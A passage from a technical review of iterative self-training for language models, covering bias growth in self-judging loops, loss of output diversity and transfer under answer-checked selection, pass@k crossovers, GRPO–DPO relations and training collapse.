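| *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, DPO runs | A rule that prefers newer outputs | No | Tested both ways |
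| *Alignment Tampering*, five rounds | GPT-4.1's rankings | No | No |
| Wang, Cai and colleagues, DPO runs | A fluency score | No | Tested both ways |
| Taori and Hashimoto | No selection | No | No |

The closest evidence from real self-judging loops that a model's own biases grow is that answers got longer and the meta-judge drifted towards high scores. Neither experiment compared the model's selections with random or outside selections from the same answers, so they do not show how much of the change came from self-judging.

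A direct test would start with a trait the model already has. Before any training, researchers could write pairs of answers that differ only in this trait and check which one the model prefers as a judge, much as *Alignment Tampering* does with its keyword. They would also need to measure whether answers with the trait tend to be better. These two measurements would predict whether the trait becomes more or less common, and the odds formula would give a rough estimate of how fast.

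The experiment would need at least three versions of the loop that differ only in how outputs are selected: by the model itself, by an outside judge, or at random. The random version would show any growth caused by the training procedure alone. Each version should run with and without restarts, with enough training per round to make the restarts a fair test. An outside measure should track the trait in every round, because a judge that shares the bias might not detect it.

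Even a small effect per round could be detected after several rounds. In the example at the start of this section, the trait rises from 20 to 23 percent in the first round, which is hard to distinguish from noise with 1,000 test prompts. By the fifth round it reaches 38 percent, far beyond the test's margin of error. Variation between training runs is a larger source of uncertainty. Amplification in the idempotence study often disappeared with a new random seed, so a single run of each version would provide very little evidence.

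## What is lost when correct answers do the selecting

A selector that checks answers against known solutions does not reward padding or flattery. But models trained on the answers it selects can lose variety in their solutions and skill on related problems. In some reinforcement-learning runs, they have also lost accuracy on the training task.

### Accuracy over four rounds

Wu, Li and Liu (2024) ran the broadest experiment of this kind in *Progress or Regress?* They used three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and four tasks: GSM8K, MATH, MBPP (short Python programs) and CommonsenseQA (multiple-choice questions about everyday situations). They first trained each model on the solutions supplied with the task. The model then wrote 50 answers to every training problem, and they marked each answer right or wrong against the known solution. They count the supervised stage as the first of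 five iterations, so there were four rounds of self-training.

The researchers compared three schemes, each continuing from the latest model. One trained only on correct answers, one used DPO on pairs of correct and incorrect answers, and one alternated between the two methods. The table shows each scheme's best accuracy, in percent, on two of the tasks.

| Task | Model | Start | Correct answers only | DPO | Alternating |
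|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Llama 2 7B | 41.6 | 53.9 | 48.5 | 52.9 |
| GSM8K | Mistral 7B | 61.8 | 68.9 | 71.0 | 72.8 |
| GSM8K | Llama 3 8B | 66.4 | 69.1 | 71.0 | 73.3 |
| MBPP | Llama 2 7B | 19.0 | 21.4 | 23.6 | 22.0 |
| MBPP | Mistral 7B | 35.2 | 35.8 | 37.0 | 36.4 |
| MBPP | Llama 3 8B | 44.2 | 44.8 | 46.4 | 45.6 |

Accuracy generally rose at first, then levelled off or dipped slightly by the fourth or fifth iteration (the third or fourth round of self-training). The gains on GSM8K are well beyond the test's error, but most of the gains on MBPP are not. MBPP has 500 test problems and a standard error of about two points.

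When more than half of the starting model's sampled answers were correct, one of the schemes with DPO did best. Below that level, training on correct answers alone did best in every case except Mistral on MATH. The exact threshold is doubtful. The paper reports that 54 percent of Llama 2's samples on MBPP were correct, but its greedy accuracy on the test was only 19 percent, so the two figures may come from different sets of problems.

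### Were the newly solved problems out of reach before?

Wu and colleagues tested whether self-training had raised accuracy by teaching the model to solve harder problems. They collected the test problems that a later version of Mistral solved with greedy decoding but the starting model did not, then gave the starting model up to 64 random tries at each one. It solved nearly all of them at least once. They conclude that self-training mainly taught the model to select correct answers it could already produce.

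One of their examples is a GSM8K problem about how many grams of chips a person can eat within a calorie limit. The correct answer is 48. Early in training, the model's greedy answer was 1,050, although 48 appeared among its random samples. By the later iterations, the greedy answer was 48.

This is good evidence that the model could already produce the correct answers, but allowing 64 tries makes the test lenient. A model that solves a problem on 5 percent of its tries has a 96 percent chance of solving it at least once in 64. Raising that 5 percent to 90 percent would be a large improvement, but the problem would not count as newly solved. CommonsenseQA has five options per question, so random guessing would almost always find the correct answer within 64 tries.

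A solution can also reach the correct answer through bad reasoning. *Reliable Self-Improvement Training by Verifying Reasoning, Not Just Answers* (2026) reports that often 20 to 40 percent of solutions with the right answer contain an arithmetic error or an inconsistency. Some of the starting model's successes were probably lucky, so the test may overstate what that model could already do.

### Less variety, even among correct answers

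To measure variety, Wu and colleagues sampled 50 answers to each problem after every iteration. They calculated the share of unique word sequences and, for mathematics, the share of unique equations. They also measured differences in meaning with Sentence-BERT, a network that maps texts with similar meanings to nearby vectors. Variety fell on all three measures and under all three schemes, both among the correct answers and among the incorrect ones. DPO preserved slightly more variety of meaning than training on correct answers alone.

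The two measures that count unique items can fall even if the model's answers are as varied as before. As accuracy rises, the model gives more correct answers to each problem, and a larger pool of answers contains more repeated phrases and equations. But the pool of incorrect answers shrinks, which should raise their share of unique phrases, and that share fell too. The Sentence-BERT measure averages over pairs of answers, so it does not have this problem. Together, these results are convincing evidence that the model's output became less varied.

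### Transfer to harder problems

Wu and colleagues also tested whether training on GSM8K helped Mistral with algebra problems from MATH, which come in five levels of difficulty. Accuracy on algebra fell over the iterations when the model trained only on correct answers, and also when it alternated between the two methods. With DPO it rose, but the relative gap between the easiest and hardest levels widened. If $a_1$ and $a_5$ are the accuracies at levels 1 and 5, the gap is

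$$\frac{a_1-a_5}{a_1}$$

The researchers conclude that DPO improved results on simple problems at the expense of complex ones, but a wider gap in accuracy between the two doesn't prove this. If accuracy rose from 40 to 50 percent at level 1 and from 10 to 11 percent at level 5, the relative gap would widen from 75 to 78 percent even though the model had improved at both levels.

The loss of transfer may not apply to larger models. The alternating scheme improved Llama 2 70B's accuracy on MATH, although it had reduced Mistral's. GSM8K accuracy still fell after the fourth iteration, and variety still declined. The researchers suggest that larger models generalize better. However, they trained the 70B model with LoRA, which adjusts a small set of added parameters instead of the whole network, and this may have preserved its other skills.

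Flawed reasoning in the training data may be one reason for the loss of transfer. *Reliable Self-Improvement Training by Verifying Reasoning, Not Just Answers* argues that when two errors cancel out, the solution passes an answer check and the model learns the bad arithmetic. These errors might do little harm on familiar problems but more on new ones. Wu and colleagues did not check the reasoning in their training data, so their experiment can't test this explanation.

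### Damage or the price of accuracy?

A model loses some variety as it becomes more accurate. A model that gives ten different wrong answers to a problem has more varied output than one that always gives the correct answer. A loss of variety among correct solutions is a better sign of damage, because a model can become more accurate without it.

As the formula for repeated selection showed, ideal selection keeps the relative odds of equally good answers fixed, so it would preserve that variety. Training in small steps does not have this property. Suppose each possible solution *i* has its own score $z_i$, with a probability $p_i$ proportional to $e^{z_i}$. Let $r_i$ be 1 if the solution is correct and 0 if not, and let *J* be the model's accuracy. If training follows the gradient of accuracy, the scores change at the rate

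$$\frac{dz_i}{dt}=p_i\,(r_i-J)$$

For two correct solutions with probabilities *a* and *b*, this gives

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{a}{b}=(a-b)(1-J)$$

The more common solution's lead therefore keeps growing as long as the model still makes mistakes. The table shows how this happens in an example with two correct solutions and one wrong answer.

| Accuracy (%) | Common correct solution (%) | Rare correct solution (%) | Ratio |
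|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 30 | 10 | 3 to 1 |
| 90 | 80 | 10 | 8 to 1 |
| 99 | 95 | 4 | 24 to 1 |

Ideal selection would have raised the rare solution to 22.5 percent by the time accuracy reached 90 percent. Here it stays at 10 percent, then falls to 4 percent as the model gains its last nine points of accuracy. Some narrowing is therefore a side effect of the usual training method and is not necessary for accuracy.

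Rath, Dandekar and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two effects in *What pass@k Cannot Measure*. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on 1,500 GSM8K problems in two ways, with three random seeds each. GRPO raised accuracy by about 5 points and reduced the average number of different final answers per problem by 1.3. Fine-tuning on the shortest correct answer out of eight increased that number by about 0.6 but lowered accuracy by one or two points.

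Most of this difference in variety came from accuracy. When the researchers compared equal numbers of wrong answers for each problem, GRPO's were only 2 to 3 percent less varied. Its correct solutions were about 15 percent less varied, measured by the share of unique three-word sequences, or about 14 percent when the researchers cut all solutions to the same length. Even that figure may be too high, because GRPO produced more correct solutions to pool.

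Pass@k did not show this narrowing. With 32 tries per problem, both models solved about 97 percent of the problems. Pass@k depends only on how often a model solves each problem, so a model that always uses the same method can score as well as one that uses five.

The entropy of a model's word choices is not a reliable substitute for pass@k either. The review *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026) describes a self-distillation experiment, in which Qwen3-8B learned from its own output. Its pass@1 rose from 71.9 to 73.4 percent, while its pass@16 fell from 83.6 to 78.5 percent. Yet the self-distilled model had higher entropy than a GRPO-trained model that solved more problems when given several tries.

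### The pass@k crossover

*Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound* (Strozzi, 2026) reports more favourable results from a loop with an exact automatic check. Qwen3-4B was given two examples of a text transformation, such as reformatting a name or date, and had to write a short program that performed it. An interpreter ran the program on further examples. In each round, the model trained only on its own programs that had passed. The easy tasks needed up to three operations and the hard ones up to four, one more than the tasks the starting model had trained on.

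Strozzi measured pass@8 and repeated the two rounds of training four times. The average gain fell from 7.2 points in round one to 1.9 in round two on easy tasks, and from 5.1 to 2.8 on hard tasks. The gains shrank faster on easy tasks, where there was less left to improve. In a separate analysis of one run, the hard-task gains grew from 3.2 to 3.9 points, which might have looked like the start of accelerating progress if Strozzi had not repeated the training.

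These measurements showed no sign of collapse. The average number of distinct correct programs per solved task rose from 2.79 to 4.05 in the training data, and the number of tasks for which the model found at least one program fitting the two visible examples also rose. The first increase partly reflects accuracy, since a model that writes more correct programs will usually write more distinct ones.

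With more tries, however, the starting model did better than the trained one.

| Tasks | Model | Pass@8 (%) | Pass@64 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Start | 46.0 | 68.0 |
| Easy | After two rounds | 53.0 | 61.5 |
| Hard | Start | 38.0 | 57.5 |
| Hard | After two rounds | 46.0 | 52.5 |

The trained model scored lower than the starting model on pass@64 in all four training runs, on both sets of tasks. This is a pass@k crossover, in which training improves results with a few tries and worsens them with many. Rath and colleagues cite a similar finding by Yue and colleagues (2025), who saw crossovers at tens to hundreds of tries with six reinforcement-learning algorithms.

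As in the earlier example with pass@1 and pass@10, a crossover happens when training makes some problems much easier and others harder. The trained model is better for someone who wants a single answer, but a system that generates 64 programs and tests them all would do better with the original. Later rounds of training can also become less effective, because correct answers that have become rare will seldom appear among the few samples each round draws.

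Strozzi concludes that the loop strengthened existing abilities and did not create new ones. Two rounds with one small model cannot show whether this is true in general. Strozzi cites ProRL, a 2025 method for much longer reinforcement learning, whose developers reported that the trained model solved problems the starting model never solved, however many tries it had. Strozzi also warns that a score of zero may reflect too few tests. For some types of task, the model solved none of the three to five examples but 5 to 38 percent of a larger sample.

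### How far reinforcement learning resembles rounds

Much of the remaining evidence comes from reinforcement learning, which usually draws new answers after every update, whereas a round of preference training may make hundreds of updates before drawing new ones. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested how much this difference matters for Llama-3.1-8B on mathematics problems with known answers. It compared GRPO with versions of DPO that drew new answers after every update, every 10, every 100, or never.

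DPO with no new answers raised accuracy on 500 MATH problems from 47.4 to 53.7 percent. GRPO and all the versions of DPO that refreshed the answers reached between 57.2 and 58.9 percent, with standard errors of more than a point. Refreshing the answers helped, but refreshing them 100 times as often made no clear difference. The experiment did not measure variety, so it cannot show whether the methods narrow a model equally.

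There is also a close mathematical connection. Let $s_i$ be the change in parameters that would make answer *i* more likely. If *c* of *N* answers to a prompt are correct, basic GRPO gives each answer a weight equal to its reward minus the group's average, and the total update is

$$\sum_i\left(r_i-\frac{c}{N}\right)s_i=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i\ \text{correct}}\ \sum_{j\ \text{wrong}}(s_i-s_j)$$

The right-hand side compares every correct answer with every wrong one. Each bracket has the same form as the bracket in DPO's gradient. *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026) proves a similar result for GRPO with binary rewards and no clipping. Both methods also learn nothing from a problem whose answers are all right or all wrong.

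DPO gives less weight to pairs it has already separated, while in GRPO a pair's weight depends on the other answers in the group. *When Are Two RLHF Objectives the Same?* (2025) proves that the two methods are not equivalent, using an example in which the same two answers differ in weight by 2.0 when they are alone and by 0.89 when two worse answers join them.

REINFORCE, the simpler algorithm that Lin used, is less like DPO. If the reward is one for correct answers and zero for wrong ones, and the average reward is not subtracted, it only raises the probability of correct answers. Each step then resembles a very small round of STaR.

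### Stopping before the losses grow

The losses can continue after accuracy has nearly stopped improving. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the MATH training problems for 20 epochs, or passes through the data, sampling eight answers to each problem. (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which come from an automatic check.) Over the last 15 epochs, average pass@1 on two harder tests, OlympiadBench and MinervaMath, rose from 37.3 to 37.7 percent, while pass@256 fell from 75.2 to 70.6 percent.

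They explain this with the derivative of pass@k. If a model solves a problem with probability *p*, a small increase in *p* improves pass@k at the rate

$$k(1-p)^{k-1}$$

Pass@256 rises with *p*, the chance that a single sample is correct, at a rate of about 198 when *p* is 0.001 and practically zero when *p* is one in eight. Once the model has answered a problem correctly in one of eight samples, further training on that problem will usually add almost nothing to pass@256, but it can still narrow the model's output. The share of training problems with at least seven correct answers out of eight rose from 16 to 64 percent during the run, so the model increasingly trained on problems it already solved almost every time.

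When the researchers trained only on problems where all eight samples were wrong, pass@256 rose above the starting model's level on the difficult tests. After ordinary training, the model also solved some problems that the starting model had failed 256 times, but it stopped solving a larger number. A few of those gains could be luck, since a model that solves a problem in one of 500 tries on average has a 60 percent chance of failing all 256.

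Their method, Bayesian Boundary Gating (BBG), gives more weight to problems with few or no successes and skips those the model already solves often. The next table compares it with stopping early. The runs without BBG use a version of REINFORCE that gives correct answers less weight. Each cell shows pass@1, then pass@256, in percent.

| Training | OlympiadBench | MinervaMath |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.5 / 78.5 | 24.4 / 80.9 |
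| 5 epochs | 36.3 / 77.4 | 36.0 / 79.4 |
| 10 epochs | 37.3 / 74.9 | 37.6 / 78.3 |
| 20 epochs | 38.5 / 73.7 | 38.9 / 77.9 |
| BBG | 37.1 / 78.5 | 37.1 / 81.1 |

On OlympiadBench, the first five epochs produced 7.8 points of the 10-point gain in pass@1 but only 1.1 points of the 4.8-point loss in pass@256. BBG avoided the loss but gave up some pass@1. Its main idea is to learn from problems with no correct sampled answers by making the sampled wrong answers less likely. This would be hard to do in a DPO loop, because these problems have no answer to label "chosen".

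### Collapse on the trained measure

In the experiments above, accuracy on the trained task mostly held up while something else declined. But in Lin's long run on programming problems, pass@1 itself collapsed. Because the reward was either one or zero, pass@1 was the average reward, so the two fell together. This differs from ordinary over-optimization, in which a model exploits a flawed stand-in for quality, and from the majority-vote collapse, in which the reward rose while accuracy fell.

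An exact and sufficiently small step along the gradient of the average reward *J* cannot cause such a fall. For a step of size η, the change is approximately

$$J(\theta+\eta\nabla J)-J(\theta)\approx\eta\,\lVert\nabla J\rVert^2\ge 0$$

In practice, training estimates the gradient from a small sample of answers and takes steps of finite size. An update that helps on the current batch can do harm elsewhere, and a bad step can leave the model with few correct answers to help it recover. Lin's own explanation is that the model narrows its output around brittle patterns that happened to earn rewards, but this remains a hypothesis because the training runs tracked only pass@1.

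The collapse was abrupt. In the chains of ten 20-step stages, which Lin calls campaigns, about 78 percent of the drop from peak to end typically came in a single step. Lin's early-stopping rule therefore sets each stage's length in advance, at three steps past the previous stage's peak, and passes the peak checkpoint to the next stage. These are the final results for the 7-billion-parameter model.

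| Method | Final pass@1 (%) | 95% interval | Seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | 11.8 | 5.2 to 18.3 | 5 |
| REINFORCE with early stopping | 22.2 | 14.1 to 28.0 | 3 |
| GRPO | 20.7 | 15.7 to 25.1 | 5 |

Early stopping and GRPO both nearly doubled the average, but their intervals overlap with that of plain REINFORCE. Early stopping seems to help by cutting off the end of each stage, whereas with GRPO the model's score fell almost as far within a stage, but the model carried more of its progress into the next. The untrained model had scored 25.0 percent on Lin's held-out Python problems, so even the better methods may not have improved it.

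A fixed KL penalty for moving away from the reference model did not help. In a shorter experiment with three 50-step stages, the model trained with plain REINFORCE ended the second stage at 75 percent and the third at 22 percent. With the penalty, it ended those stages at 10 and 8 percent. Lin suggests that the penalty kept the model in each stage close to the damaged model from the stage before.

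Other figures in the paper make it unclear how much ability the models lost. One run ended its first stage at 0 percent, but the next stage, starting from that run's checkpoint, began at 63 percent. After five stages of plain REINFORCE, the 7B models averaged 12.3 percent on one set of held-out Python problems and 41.5 percent on another. An untrained 32B model scored 37.7 and 34.2 percent on the same two sets, so a difference in difficulty does not explain the gap. The scores may depend heavily on which problems the model is given.

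A correct reward does not always lead to collapse, even with REINFORCE. Chen, Zheng and colleagues used it as a baseline for 140 steps, and pass@1 on 500 MATH problems rose from 64.5 to 75.5 percent. Their runs used large batches, a declining learning rate, and a reward of minus one for wrong answers. Any of these differences, or the change from programming to mathematics, could explain the greater stability.
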